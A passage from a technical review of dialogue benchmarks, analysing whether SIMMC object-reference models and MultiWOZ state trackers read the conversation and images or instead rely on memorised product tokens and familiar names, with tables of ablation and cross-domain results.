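| List of objects the assistant mentioned | 48.93 | −11.90 |
| Customer's words | 33.72 | −27.11 |

The image may still matter even though removing the image features lowered the score only slightly, because the descriptions also come from the image and the team didn't remove both at once. When they replaced the vision model's descriptions with correct ones, the score rose to 70.71, so better recognition of colours and types would help a great deal.

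Removing the IDs from the descriptions lowered performance almost exactly as much as removing the list of mentioned objects. This would be expected if the model used the IDs mainly to match the two, for example by linking the description of object 56 to the assistant's recent mention of 56. Such matching would still work if the objects were renumbered, but not if either the IDs or the list were removed. If the numbers had also helped by themselves, through a preference for low ones or a link between numbers and garments, removing them from the descriptions should have lowered performance noticeably more than removing the list.

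Without the customer's words, the model scored 33.72, within a point of the copying rule, which fits the same explanation. It still had images and descriptions of every object but no request to compare them with, so recently mentioned objects were probably its best guess.

Adding each object's ID did not help Huang and colleagues' system, whose score fell from 56.3 with two kinds of image features to 55.1. This is probably because the model had nothing to match the IDs to. It read the conversation as ordinary text, apparently without object numbers, and Huang and colleagues had not yet added the flag for earlier mentions. The 1.2-point drop is small enough to be chance, and they kept the ID in later versions, so the result shows only that a system can score well without it.

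### One symbol for each product

Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues also tried replacing each scene ID with a global object token, whose meaning stays the same from scene to scene.

| Version of the LXMERT model | Object F1 |
|---|---|
| Scene IDs | 60.83 |
| Scene IDs, with correct descriptions | 70.71 |
| Global tokens | 68.53 |
| Global tokens, without image features | 66.72 |
| Global tokens, without descriptions | 70.29 |
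| Global tokens, with correct descriptions | 70.53 |

The tokens added 7.7 points. Removing the descriptions raised the score again, probably because a third of them were wrong and contradicted what the model had learned about the token. With tokens and no descriptions, the model did about as well as with scene IDs and perfect descriptions. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues read the 70.53 in the last row as a sign that descriptions could still contribute vital information, but that score is only 0.24 points above the version without descriptions. The tokens seem to have supplied nearly everything that a correct colour and type would have added.

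A token can also hold finer detail than a description. The descriptions use only 169 combinations of colour and type, and they merge similar shades such as light blue and blue. The catalogue has at least 345 products, each with its own token, so many products must share a description.

### How a token comes to stand for "red jacket"

A new token starts out as a list of random numbers, with no connection to any colour or garment. The connection forms during training, and a stripped-down model shows how. Suppose that JACKET-17, the red jacket, has one number for each word a customer might use, all starting at zero. To judge whether a customer means JACKET-17, the model adds up the numbers for the words in her request to get a score s, and converts it to a probability:

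p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

After each training example, the model adds (y − p) to the number for every word in the request, where y is 1 if she meant JACKET-17 and 0 otherwise. This is the standard update for logistic regression with a step size of 1. Three requests, each from a scene that contains the jacket, change the numbers as follows (words such as "the" and "one" are left out).

| Request | Did she mean JACKET-17? | p | red | jacket | blue | left |
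|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The red jacket on the left" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "The blue one on the left" | No | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.62 | −0.12 |
| "The red jacket" | Yes | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.62 | −0.12 |

The number for "left" goes up and then down, because the jacket hangs in different places in different scenes. Its colour and type never change, so the numbers for "red" and "jacket" keep growing. In a test scene, JACKET-17 might be object 23. When a customer asks for the red jacket, the score is 0.77 + 0.77 = 1.54, which gives a probability of 82%, and the system answers 23 without processing the image or looking up the jacket's colour.

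A real system uses hundreds of numbers per token and many layers of computation, but repeated pairings of words and products have the same effect. Lee, Kwon and colleagues, who won the competition's coreference task, made the process more direct. In *Tackling Situated Multi-Modal Task-Oriented Dialogs with a Single Transformer Model*, they trained their model to name the colour, type, price and other attributes of each object from its IDs. The token still held this information at test time.

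SimpleMTOD, a system built by Hemanthage and colleagues, learned the attributes without that extra help. It is a version of GPT-2 that reads and writes catalogue tokens, which a program converts back into scene IDs, and it never received the catalogue's colours or types. To see what the tokens represented, the researchers gave it the request "I need a yellow shirt" and recorded which product it chose to offer.

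| Request | List of the scene's products in the input? | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow shirt | No | INV_146, a yellow shirt (13.75%) | INV_247, a yellow shirt (13.04%) |
| Yellow shirt | Yes | INV_247, a yellow shirt (92.63%) | INV_199, a pink shirt (7.17%) |
| Pink shirt | Yes | INV_199, a pink shirt (99.79%) | INV_247, a yellow shirt (0.19%) |

Without the list, the model divided its confidence between yellow shirts, and its first choice was not in the shop. With the list, it chose the yellow shirt that was there. Changing one word of the request switched the choice to the pink shirt. This is better evidence than the paper's heat maps, which show only which words the model gave weight to. But it is a single example, and Hemanthage and colleagues don't report how often such a change has this effect.

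The official baseline, also built on GPT-2, scored 36.6 on the benchmark with scene IDs, while an early version of SimpleMTOD scored 67.6 with catalogue tokens. Neither model's input listed the contents of the scene. The tokens help most obviously when the customer chooses among objects that the assistant has mentioned. After the sentence about the dresses, the baseline's input contains "42 14 36", while SimpleMTOD's contains three product tokens, one of which the model has learned to associate with grey. Training differences may account for some of the 31-point gap, and SimpleMTOD also uses information about the scene to convert its tokens back to scene IDs. A later version, whose input also listed the products and placed each in one of nine regions of the image, such as top left, scored 73.5.

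### Shortcut or catalogue lookup?

Lee and colleagues defend the tokens by arguing that an assistant in a virtual shop would already have the catalogue and the layout, so it would not need a vision model. The information stored in the token is also accurate, since JACKET-17 is red in every scene.

A catalogue stores an object's colour in a table, while a learned token stores it in the model's parameters. A system that uses the table can handle a new jacket as soon as someone adds a row for it, but the new jacket's token is a list of random numbers until someone retrains the model. If the shop changed JACKET-17 from red to blue and kept its catalogue ID, a model that relied on the token would still treat it as red. Using the token also gets round the competition's ban on looking up colours at test time. A score that depends on global tokens therefore reflects a shortcut if it is meant to measure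 whether a model can find "the red one" by its appearance.

Banning the tokens would not necessarily stop a model from memorising the catalogue. Huang and colleagues gave their UNITER system a sentence stating each object's price, brand, size and customer rating, all of which the rules allow at test time. This raised the score from 58.2 to 66.5, a gain about as large as the one from global tokens. Some of the gain may come from customers who mention a brand or a size. But a price of $59.99, a rating of 4.1 and the brand Downtown Stylists together probably identify one product, or very few, so the model could also use the sentence as a catalogue ID.

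Images raise the same difficulty. In their later paper, Lee and colleagues replaced the catalogue tokens with features from a vision network and scored 73.5 on the public test split, compared with 74.3 for their winning competition entry, so the win evidently didn't depend on the tokens. Training the model to name each object's attributes mattered far more. Without that training, the score of a smaller version of the image-based model fell from 71.9 to 58.6. Yet the same products appear in the training and test images, so the network could recognise a jacket from training and recall its attributes, much as it would with a token. The image-based version also kept the brand and price.

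Whether an object ID works as a label or as a shortcut depends on what the model connects it to. The winning system also uses scene IDs, but this doesn't make it a shortcut learner, because it links each ID to the object's location and attributes. A number in the conversation can then be matched to a particular object in the scene. The baseline receives only the numbers of mentioned objects. In *What are you referring to?*, Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and colleagues (2023) suspect that its reliance on these numbers is part of why its score falls after clarification questions.

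Long, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a rival team that won the coreference task in the following competition, make a broader criticism in *Improving Situated Conversational Agents with Step-by-Step Multi-modal Logic Reasoning*. They write that the gains of earlier SIMMC systems "partially come from shortcuts", by which they mean copying keywords from the conversation and answering from text without visual reasoning. They don't mention ID numbers. They cite studies of other tasks, mainly questions about images, and don't measure how much of any SIMMC score is due to shortcuts.

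The paper's main evidence is its own system, which scored 94.40 with a component that works through complex requests in steps and 79.65 without it. The comparison shows that the component helps, but not that the rest of the system was using shortcuts, since a model that grounds words without shortcuts, but clumsily, would also improve with help. The component also has its own catalogue method, which finds an object in the image and identifies the product by comparing the cropped picture with stored product pictures. This is a true lookup, and it could in principle handle a new jacket as soon as the shop added a picture of it.

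Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their competition entry cannot handle products that weren't in its training data. This weakness couldn't show up on the ordinary test sets, but it can lower scores sharply. A model that Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle trained only on fashion scored 70.93 on fashion dialogues and 6.41 on furniture dialogues.

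## Can models identify objects they were never trained on?

SIMMC's clothes shops and furniture shop have no products in common, so a researcher can train a model on one type of shop and test it on the other. Anything the model learned about JACKET-17, for example, won't help it when a customer asks about a sofa.

If the model does well in the new department, memorised products can't be the reason. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may depend on product tokens, or it may struggle with new words such as "end table", new layouts or a smaller training set. Furniture scenes are also less crowded and therefore easier, so the fashion-trained model's furniture score should be compared with that of the same network trained on furniture. An encoder based on the language model BART scored 6.41 on furniture after training on fashion and 78.78 after training on furniture. Random answers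 score about 5 on the test split as a whole.

### Reading descriptions instead of recalling products

Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle wanted a method that would work on products a model had never encountered, so they gave general-purpose language models a written description of each object. One describes a brown wooden table from the brand Modern Arts, rated 3.5 and priced at $499, on the left of the image. Descriptions in full sentences worked better than the same facts in a structured data format.

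The prompt sets out five steps:

1. Pick out the phrases that could refer to an object.
2. List the attributes they express, such as type, colour and location.
3. Find the objects whose descriptions match.
4. If several match, use the earlier conversation to choose.
5. Write the ID numbers, or leave the answer empty if unsure.

In one worked example, the customer wants "the brown table" next to the black chair. The scene has only one brown table, object 6, so the answer is 6.

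The researchers tested seven open models on 8,609 customer turns from SIMMC 2.1, without training any of them on the dataset. The object F1 scores were as follows.

| Model | Instructions only | With three examples | With examples and the five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 39.90 | 47.10 | 51.55 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 25.64 | 26.58 | 40.37 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 37.09 | 39.77 | 45.45 |
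| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 36.12 | 40.86 | 53.35 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 38.53 | 42.03 | 55.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), 8 billion | 34.19 | 36.77 | 48.24 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 39.95 | 51.14 | 60.02 |

The rule of repeating the objects the assistant last mentioned scored 33 on SIMMC 2.0. With instructions alone, the largest model scored only seven points higher. Adding examples raised its score by 11.19 points (the paper reports 14.34, which doesn't match its own scores), and adding the five steps raised it by nearly nine more.

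The steps made the models name fewer objects. Llama 3.3's precision rose from 39.3 to 58.7, while its recall fell from 73.1 to 61.4. *Multimodal Coreference Resolution* (Santorum Varela, 2022), a Cambridge master's dissertation on SIMMC 2.0, reports that half of the turns in this test split refer to no object. A model can therefore gain a lot just by learning when to leave the answer empty. The steps may also have helped the models match words to descriptions, but Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle didn't repeat their input-removal tests with the steps in place.

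### Copying or matching?

The models also receive the IDs of objects mentioned earlier, and they can copy these even in a shop whose stock is new to them. Santorum Varela found that 57% of the correct objects in the test split had already been mentioned in the conversation. A model that named all of those objects and no others would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 57%, which gives an F1 of about 73%. Even a high F1 on new stock could therefore come largely from copying.

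Recall is more informative than F1 here. When Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle removed the descriptions, Llama 3.3's F1 hardly changed because two large changes cancelled out.

| Llama 3.3 with three examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 39.32 | 73.12 | 51.14 |
| No object descriptions | 56.87 | 45.43 | 50.51 |
| No earlier object IDs | 34.69 | 70.70 | 46.54 |

Copying could account for a recall of 45, but not 73. Even if Llama found every previously mentioned object, at least 16 of those 73 points must have come from objects not mentioned before, so it found more than a third of those objects. Guessing can't explain this, because naming a third of the objects in each scene at random would have pushed precision well below 10%.

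Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle conclude that the models rely mainly on earlier mentions. The F1 scores support this, especially for Qwen2.5. With instructions only, Qwen's F1 fell 9.9 points without the earlier IDs and 4.9 without the descriptions, while Llama's fell 4.3 and 2.8. But in the table above, Llama's recall fell by less than three points without the IDs and by nearly 28 without the descriptions. Llama, the larger model, therefore does match words to descriptions, but it also names many objects the customer isn't referring to.

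### From fashion to furniture and back

For the cross-domain test, Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle took the worked examples or the training data from a single department, then tested each model on both departments.

| System | Furniture test, after furniture | Furniture test, after fashion | Fashion test, after fashion | Fashion test, after furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART encoder, trained | 78.78 | 6.41 | 70.93 | 5.44 |
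| Qwen2.5, examples and steps | 60.59 | 63.22 | 52.60 | 45.18 |
| Llama 3.3, examples and steps | 60.85 | 59.28 | 59.96 | 54.80 |
| Qwen2.5, trained | 63.05 | 67.06 | 55.98 | 51.34 |
| Llama 3.3, trained | 64.60 | 75.51 | 73.62 | 59.66 |

Llama trained only on fashion scored 75.51 on furniture, and memorised furniture cannot have contributed to that score. It scored about three points below the BART encoder trained on furniture but 11 points above Llama trained on furniture, probably because the fashion data has nearly twice as many dialogues and more crowded scenes. On fashion, Llama scored 14 points lower when trained on furniture than when trained on fashion.

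Asking the trained models to follow the five steps usually lowered their scores. The fashion-trained Llama's score on furniture, for example, fell from 75.51 to 65.04. The training had taught the models to write the IDs straight away, so the steps may have interfered with this.

The comparison with BART doesn't isolate the effect of identifiers, because Llama is also a far larger model with much broader training.

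### Which parts of the older systems transfer?

Santorum Varela compared two systems closer in size: Lee and colleagues' BART system, which uses global object tokens, and Huang and colleagues' UNITER system, which uses images. When he removed the object IDs from UNITER, its score on the ordinary test rose from 72.6 to 75.8.

In the table below, "both" means training on the ordinary training set, which covers both departments. "Other only" means training only on the department not used in the test.

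| System | Furniture test, both | Furniture test, other only | Fashion test, both | Fashion test, other only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER, no IDs | 84.3 | 52.5 | 73.6 | 42.5 |
| BART | 86.0 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 20.0 |
| BART, with brand, price and similar attributes | 86.1 | 45.7 | 73.1 | 19.4 |
| BART, with colour and type as well | 86.8 | 51.6 | 74.3 | 21.0 |

BART lost 43 points on furniture and 52 on fashion, which is consistent with it relying on product tokens. But UNITER, which used no IDs, lost more than 30 points on each, so reliance on tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Both systems also had less data when trained on one department.

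A second experiment tested the effects of new items and new surroundings separately. Santorum Varela trained the systems on fashion dialogues from all but one of the clothes shops, then tested them in those shops, in the omitted shop and on furniture.

| System | Familiar shops | New shop, same products | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER, no IDs | 69.4 | 62.1 | 54.9 |
| BART | 71.2 | 74.4 | 45.6 |

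BART's score rose in a new shop with familiar products, probably because that shop has about 20 objects per scene, compared with 30 in the others. The score fell sharply only when the products changed, as it would if BART had memorised the catalogue. UNITER depended more on the surroundings and less on the products than BART did.

Attribute lists did not reliably fix the problem. Santorum Varela added them alongside BART's tokens and did not test them without the tokens. The full list raised the furniture score from 43.1 to 51.6 on about 2,000 test examples. On a larger set of about 9,500, after training on the same fashion data, the full list barely changed the score (45.6 without it and 45.1 with it), and adding only brand, price and similar attributes lowered it to 37.3. During training, BART can already get a product's colour and type from its token, so it may never have learned to use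 the list.

His BART still scored much higher on unseen furniture than Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle's later version (43.1 compared with 6.41). His model received scene IDs and earlier mentions, which a model can match even when the furniture is new. Their near-random score may therefore reflect how they set up their version rather than a general limit of BART.

Santorum Varela also asked three people to do the task on 100 turns. They averaged 82.2, about level with the best systems, and he suggests that the models may already perform at human level. For objects that had not come up earlier in the dialogue, the people scored 61.0 and BART scored 82.6, even though BART never processes the image. The sample has few such objects, but the gap is plausible because people had to judge from the picture which of several dark jeans counted as "dark blue", while BART had learned the catalogue's colour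 labels. The comparison with people therefore holds only for catalogue items the models saw in training.

A model can also look objects up in the catalogue instead of memorising it. *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (Ferro and Lopez de Lacalle, 2026) tried this on SIMMC's response task. The language model used one tool to list the visible attributes of the objects in the scene and another to search prices, brands and ratings. A second language model graded the replies, and the table shows the percentage that scored at least 3 out of 5.

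| System | Furniture test, after furniture | Furniture test, after fashion | Fashion test, after fashion | Fashion test, after furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 15% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Model with tools | 25% | 22% | 21% | 20% |

The tool-using model's scores fell little when the stock changed, but they were low in both departments. Some replies also don't require knowledge of the objects. In a separate test with human graders, a language model with no object information replied correctly to 30% of fashion turns and 25% of furniture turns. It did best on simple requests such as adding an item to the cart.

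### Objects that a model has to see

All these language models received correct descriptions as text, so they never had to recognise a colour or a garment. In a real shop, another component would have to produce the descriptions, and it could get them wrong, as Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues' vision model often did. The text can also leave out the detail needed to identify an object. One of Ijurco and Lopez de Lacalle's example scenes has two white end tables with the same brand, price, rating and location ("left"). No model could tell from these descriptions which table a customer meant by "the one nearer the wall".

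Some researchers have worked from the images instead. *Which One Are You Referring To?* (Lovenia, Cahyawijaya and Fung, 2023) improved on the SIMMC 2.1 baselines by about 20% in F1 with a method that aligns the scene with the dialogue. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) criticises systems that need a predefined catalogue and reports better results from a model that processes the conversation as text before adding the image.

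The same order helped in *MM-Conv* (Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues, 2026), which recorded people in virtual reality talking about simulated apartments. It then tested whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, could draw a box around the object that a phrase referred to. For pronouns such as "it", Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 5.9% of the time without the earlier conversation and 30.4% with it. Its success rate rose to 50.3% when it first used the text alone to replace the pronoun with a description such as "the wall painting". Most of the difficulty with pronouns therefore lay in using the conversation. But the model also had trouble with the images, since it found only 53.2% of objects that the speaker had named explicitly. People who saw the picture and the conversation clicked on the right object for 55.4% of pronouns, though a click is easier to get right than a box.

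Results on other tasks are mixed. *FewMMBench* (2026) reports that several recent models scored well at matching pronouns and phrases to images, but attributes this partly to the task's regular wording. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (Junker, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models still had trouble with colour descriptions whose meaning depends on the other colours in view.

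In *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) tested models on instructions given to a robot in real kitchens, offices and living rooms. The instructions were in Japanese, which often omits the object, so a speaker can just say "pass". When the object was omitted, Qwen3-VL identified the right one 24.2% of the time without the earlier conversation and 84.5% with it. When the speaker named an object but the room held several of that kind, the earlier conversation raised the model's success rate only from 55.2% to 62.1%.

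The researchers also asked the model whether each instruction was ambiguous, without showing it the conversation. It flagged every instruction that omitted the object, but only 32.8% of those that named an object with several examples in view, such as "pass me the mug" with two mugs on the table. The model can detect an omitted object from the text alone, but it needs the image to detect a second mug. This version of Qwen3-VL has 8 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

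## Do state trackers follow the conversation or recall familiar names?

Hotels, restaurants and towns play the same role in MultiWOZ as products do in SIMMC. When a user asks for a train to Ely, a state tracker can fill the destination slot by using her sentence or by choosing a likely town from those it learned in training. The ordinary test rarely distinguishes these two methods because almost all the names in it also appear in training. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *CoCo*, examined seven slots for names and places and found that between 94.5% and 99.6% of their values in the development and test sets also appear in the training set.

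The overlap between training and test values predates MultiWOZ. Xu and Hu (2018) report in *An End-to-end Approach for Handling Unknown Slot Values in Dialogue State Tracking* that every value in the test set of DSTC2, an earlier benchmark, also appeared in the training data. To study unseen values, they had to cut the number of food types in the training data from 74 to 48.

### How uneven the names are

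Some names are also far more common than others. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, found that "cambridge" fills about half of the train destinations, although the data contain 13 destinations. They measured this imbalance for every slot with normalised Shannon entropy. If a slot has R possible values, and value i makes up a share rᵢ of the cases, then

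H = sum over all values of rᵢ × log_R(1/rᵢ)

The result is 0 if one value fills the slot every time and 1 if all values are equally common. Take a slot with only four towns:

| Town | Share | log₄(1/share) | Share × log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ely | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Norwich | 1/8 | 1.5 | 0.1875 |
| Leicester | 1/8 | 1.5 | 0.1875 |

The last column adds up to 0.875, which looks close to even although one town has half the cases. Qian and colleagues therefore also report normalised min-entropy, which depends only on the most common value. It equals log_R(1/r) for that value's share r, here log₄(2) = 0.5. (Their printed formula has "max" where it needs "min". With 13 destinations and a top share of one half, the corrected formula gives 0.27, which matches the 0.269 in their results.)

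For train destinations, the two measures are 0.753 and 0.269. Booking days are distributed almost perfectly evenly, with a Shannon entropy of 0.999. The hotel internet slot is at the other extreme, with the value "yes" 10,023 times, "no" 326 times and "free" 9 times.

The imbalance partly reflects the real world, so Qian and colleagues don't treat it as an error in the data. They point out that it can help a model that has little training data. It does harm when the model outputs the common value instead of relying on what the user said. In one of their examples, a user looking for a train mentions only the day, Wednesday. SimpleTOD, the GPT-2 system that also did badly on paraphrased MultiWOZ turns, records the day correctly but adds "cambridge" as the destination, which nobody has mentioned.

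### Replacing the names

To find out how much trackers depend on familiar names, Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the test conversations with names from SGD that never occur in MultiWOZ's training data. They tested DST-BART, a tracker they had made by fine-tuning BART. Its joint goal accuracy fell from 56.0 to 27.0, a drop of 29 percentage points and more than half of its score. (They label the 56.0 as a result on version 2.1 of MultiWOZ, but elsewhere in the paper it belongs to version 2.2, and the score on 2.1 is 57.9.)

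Some of the wrong answers are names that appear nowhere in the conversation. In one dialogue, the assistant offers a guesthouse with the new name "hotel kings cross", and the user accepts. DST-BART gets the price range, stars, parking, day, number of guests and length of stay right. It also correctly copies "cinelux almaden cinema", which is also unfamiliar, but it outputs "a and b guest house" for the hotel. The model can evidently copy a new name but doesn't do so reliably.

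A single wrong name makes the whole record count as wrong, so a drop of this size can occur even when the tracker gets most of the names right. If every record contained three new names and mistakes on them were independent, getting each name right 78% of the time would cut the score from 56 to about 27, since 0.78³ is about 0.47.

Faulty labels also lower the scores. The correct answer printed for the guesthouse dialogue includes a second attraction, "saint johns college", that the conversation never mentions, so no tracker could have got that turn right by reading. The original labels are also inconsistent. If the assistant suggests All Saints Church and the user asks for more details, some annotators recorded the church and others did not. Qian and colleagues made such labels consistent, which changed more than 70% of the dialogues, and DST-BART's score rose from 56.0 to 67.4 when it was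 trained and tested on the new labels. Inconsistent labelling therefore explains part of why the original score was 56 rather than 100. It doesn't explain the fall to 27 well, because the same inconsistencies were there before anyone changed the names.

### A tracker that can only copy

A different kind of tracker casts some doubt on memorisation as the whole explanation. TripPy, which Heck, van Niekerk and colleagues (2020) introduced in *TripPy*, has no list of possible values and cannot write a name of its own. For each slot, a component called a slot gate decides at every turn whether to leave the slot alone, record that the user doesn't mind, or copy in a value. The value can come from three places:

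- the user's own words, as in "a train to Ely";
- the assistant's last offer, if the user accepts it without repeating the name;
- another slot, as when the user wants a taxi to the restaurant she has just booked.

The team replaced most of the values in the test set with invented but sensible ones, which made about 84% of the distinct slot-value pairs new. Most slots kept their accuracy. The main exception was the train domain, where accuracy fell by more than average.

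In *Robust Dialogue State Tracking with Weak Supervision and Sparse Data*, Heck, Lubis and colleagues (2022) ran TripPy on both altered test sets. It scored 55.3 on the ordinary test, 40.1 on the set with their own replacements, and 29.2 on Qian and colleagues' set, close to DST-BART's 27.0. TripPy can't produce a remembered name, so something other than recall must explain its similar score.

Heck and colleagues attribute this to replacement names that don't suit their slots. In the set that Qian and colleagues built, a hotel may be given a street name, and a railway stop may be given the name of a restaurant. When the dialogue mentions a train to a place that sounds like a restaurant, the slot gate may fill the wrong slot or none. On this set, the gate's accuracy fell by 23.3% in relative terms for train slots and by 6.4% for the others. Hiding the names in the assistant's earlier turns,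 which forces the model to rely more on the surrounding words, raised the score of an improved version, TripPy-R, from 29.7 to 36.0. The same change added less than a point on the set whose names suit their slots.

This explanation has good evidence, but it accounts for only part of the fall. TripPy lost 15 points even when the new names suited their slots, and another 11 on the set with odd names. The 11 points only roughly measure the effect of odd names, because the two sets differ in other ways. For example, Heck and colleagues replaced more kinds of value, which should have made their set harder. The train slots also did worst in the 2020 test, where the names were sensible. The original data had only 13 destinations, so the gate may have learned to recognise a train request partly by the town. That would also be reliance on familiar names, but it differs from writing "cambridge" unprompted.

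### New names of the right kind

A third test set avoids the mismatch. Soltau, Shafran and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)*, the report on a competition for trackers that work from speech. They replaced each town with one of 12,655 towns in the United States, each hotel with an American hotel and each restaurant with one in New York. They also shifted the times and kept every replacement consistent within each dialogue.

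The table compares results for written input on all three altered sets. "Seq2seq" is a tracker that generates the record as text, and D3ST is a later design that also reads a short description of each slot.

| Tracker | Replacement names | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DST-BART | Sometimes the wrong kind | 56.0 | 27.0 |
| TripPy | Sometimes the wrong kind | 55.3 | 29.2 |
| TripPy | Right kind | 55.3 | 40.1 |
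| Seq2seq | Right kind, times shifted | 55.4 | 20.8 |
| D3ST, base size | Right kind, times shifted | 54.2 | 22.0 |
| D3ST, large | Right kind, times shifted | 54.5 | 25.2 |
| D3ST, XXL | Right kind, times shifted | 57.8 | 43.1 |

The seq2seq tracker lost almost 35 points, more than DST-BART did, so a tracker that generates values can fail this badly even when none of the replacements are odd. Its errors also point to memorisation. Given "i want to go to new york", it wrote "cambridge" as the destination, and for a train leaving at 17:41 it wrote 17:43, a time from the original data. A booking system could reasonably tell the user that it doesn't serve New York, but it shouldn't sell her a ticket to Cambridge instead.

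TripPy and the seq2seq tracker were tested on different replacements, and the shifted times gave the seq2seq tracker more chances to make mistakes. Even so, the results fit how each tracker works. A tracker that can only copy loses points when it misjudges which slot to fill, while one that generates text can also write a name it has learned.

The largest D3ST model, with 11 billion parameters, lost 15 points, while the base version lost 32. Both use the same slot descriptions, so the difference is probably due to size. Today's language models are much larger and may well copy unfamiliar names more reliably than any tracker in the table.

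### Training on varied names

If trackers fail because they could do well in training by learning names, more varied training data should help. Soltau and colleagues made about 100 times as much training data by substituting random towns, restaurants and times, using different lists of names from those used for the test. Training on this data raised every model's joint goal accuracy on the written test with new names.

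| Tracker | Original training data | With varied names |
|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq | 20.1 | 41.7 |
| D3ST, base size | 22.0 | 41.6 |
| D3ST, large | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| D3ST, XXL | 43.1 | 52.8 |

The models can't have memorised the test names from these lists, so they must have become better at copying. Jacqmin, Druart and colleagues (2023), who won the competition with *OLISIA*, got a similar effect with less data. They fine-tuned the language model T5-Large on a single altered copy of the training set, with names from the map database OpenStreetMap. Accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.2 on synthetic speech and from 26.8 to 33.2 on people's paraphrased speech.

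Speech recognition errors account for much of the remaining gap between those scores and the usual mid-50s. When Jacqmin and colleagues gave their best single model a correct transcript, it scored 51.1 on the test set with new names. A mid-sized tracker can therefore handle unfamiliar names almost as well as familiar ones, provided it can't do well on its training data without reading the names.

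Familiar names also hid how much speech recognition errors hurt state trackers. In Soltau and colleagues' experiments with the original names, the seq2seq tracker scored 58.1 on written input and 47.2 on speech, and training on speech transcripts raised the speech score to 56.0. But a tracker that tends to write "cambridge" will often be right even when the speech recogniser garbles the name. On the set with new names, a seq2seq tracker trained on varied names scored 41.7 on written input and 24.1 on people's paraphrased speech, and training on transcripts raised the speech score only to 25.6.

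### Changing what the user asks for

Testing trackers on new names doesn't show whether they also rely on familiar combinations of details. Users in MultiWOZ tend to give the same details together. In restaurant requests, the number of people usually comes with a day or a time. Food type makes up only 2.1% of the slots that appear with the number of people in the training set and 1.6% in the test set, so the benchmark contains few requests like "a Chinese restaurant for eight". Li and colleagues developed CoCo (controllable counterfactuals) to produce such requests automatically. If a user has asked for British food at 18:00, the method works as follows.

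1. Take the slots and values from this turn: food = British, time = 18:00.
2. Drop, change or add slots. For example, drop the time, change British to Sichuan and add people = 2.
3. Have a small language model write several versions of the user's turn from the new list and the assistant's previous turn. Li and colleagues trained this model on MultiWOZ's own conversations.
4. Discard any version that leaves out a value on the list, such as one that doesn't mention the two people.
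5. Discard any version that mentions a slot not on the list. A separate classifier checks for this, because the writing model often adds a time out of habit when it mentions the number of people.
6. Update the correct record to match the new turn.

A variant called CoCo+ keeps the user's original sentence and changes only the values in it whenever no version passes both checks.

Li and colleagues tested TripPy, SimpleTOD and TRADE, an older tracker that can either copy words or generate them. As a comparison, they first paraphrased the users' turns by translating them into German and back. This cost the trackers at most two points, so a change of wording alone did little damage. Unseen values from within MultiWOZ cost up to 11.8 points, and values from outside it about ten more. With outside values and rare combinations of slots together, under CoCo+, TRADE fell from 49.4 to 18.6 and TripPy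 from 61.3 to 35.5. (TripPy starts higher here than in other papers because Li and colleagues tidied the answers differently before scoring.)

TRADE's result overstates how well it handled the turns that CoCo altered. It scored 13.8 points on turns where the user adds nothing to the record, which CoCo does not change, so it got very few of the altered turns right.

Li and colleagues also generated tests with one operation left out, using CoCo without the fallback.

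| Operations used | TRADE | SimpleTOD | TripPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, change and add | 26.2 | 31.6 | 42.3 |
| No changed values | 34.1 | 40.9 | 48.3 |
| No added slots | 30.4 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| No dropped slots | 25.7 | 31.1 | 42.1 |

TRADE and SimpleTOD, which can generate names, gained most when the test kept the original values, while TripPy gained most when the test added no slots. This agrees with the replaced-name results, since a tracker that copies names should handle an unfamiliar name better than an unexpected combination of requests.

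### Are the altered conversations fair?

Three people with a background in language technology judged samples of 100 turns and decided each case by majority vote. They considered 87% of the original turns human-like, compared with 82% of the generated turns with rare combinations. The labels matched the words in 85% of the original turns and 96% of the generated ones, so bad labels can't explain the fall in scores.

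Some of the values are peculiar, however. Those from outside MultiWOZ include parties of 30 to 39 people and hotel stays of 30 to 39 nights. Slots that normally hold a weekday, such as the day of a train journey, receive dates like "april 11th". The training data cover nearly everything in the MultiWOZ test set, so the only unseen food types from within MultiWOZ were the misspellings "europeon", "brazliian" and "weish". A tracker that correctly wrote "european" could be marked wrong on that turn.

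These oddities also affect the most encouraging result, which Li and colleagues got by retraining the trackers on MultiWOZ plus conversations generated by CoCo+. TripPy's score on the hardest test recovered from 35.5 to 56.2, and its score on the ordinary test rose slightly, from 61.3 to 62.6. But when Yang and colleagues filtered easy examples out of MultiWOZ, their model lost five points on the ordinary test. Adding varied examples may have avoided this drop because it leaves the useful patterns in the data.

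None of the outside values in the new training conversations appear in the test, but many have the same format as the test values. Party sizes in the training conversations range from 20 to 29, and dates run from "march 11th" to "march 20th". TripPy's accuracy had fallen most on the train slots and the hotel booking day, and the test uses dates for both the train day and the hotel day. Some of the recovery probably came from learning that a date can fill a day slot, and the rest from handling new names and combinations better. The overall score doesn't separate these gains.

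### Recommending films already mentioned

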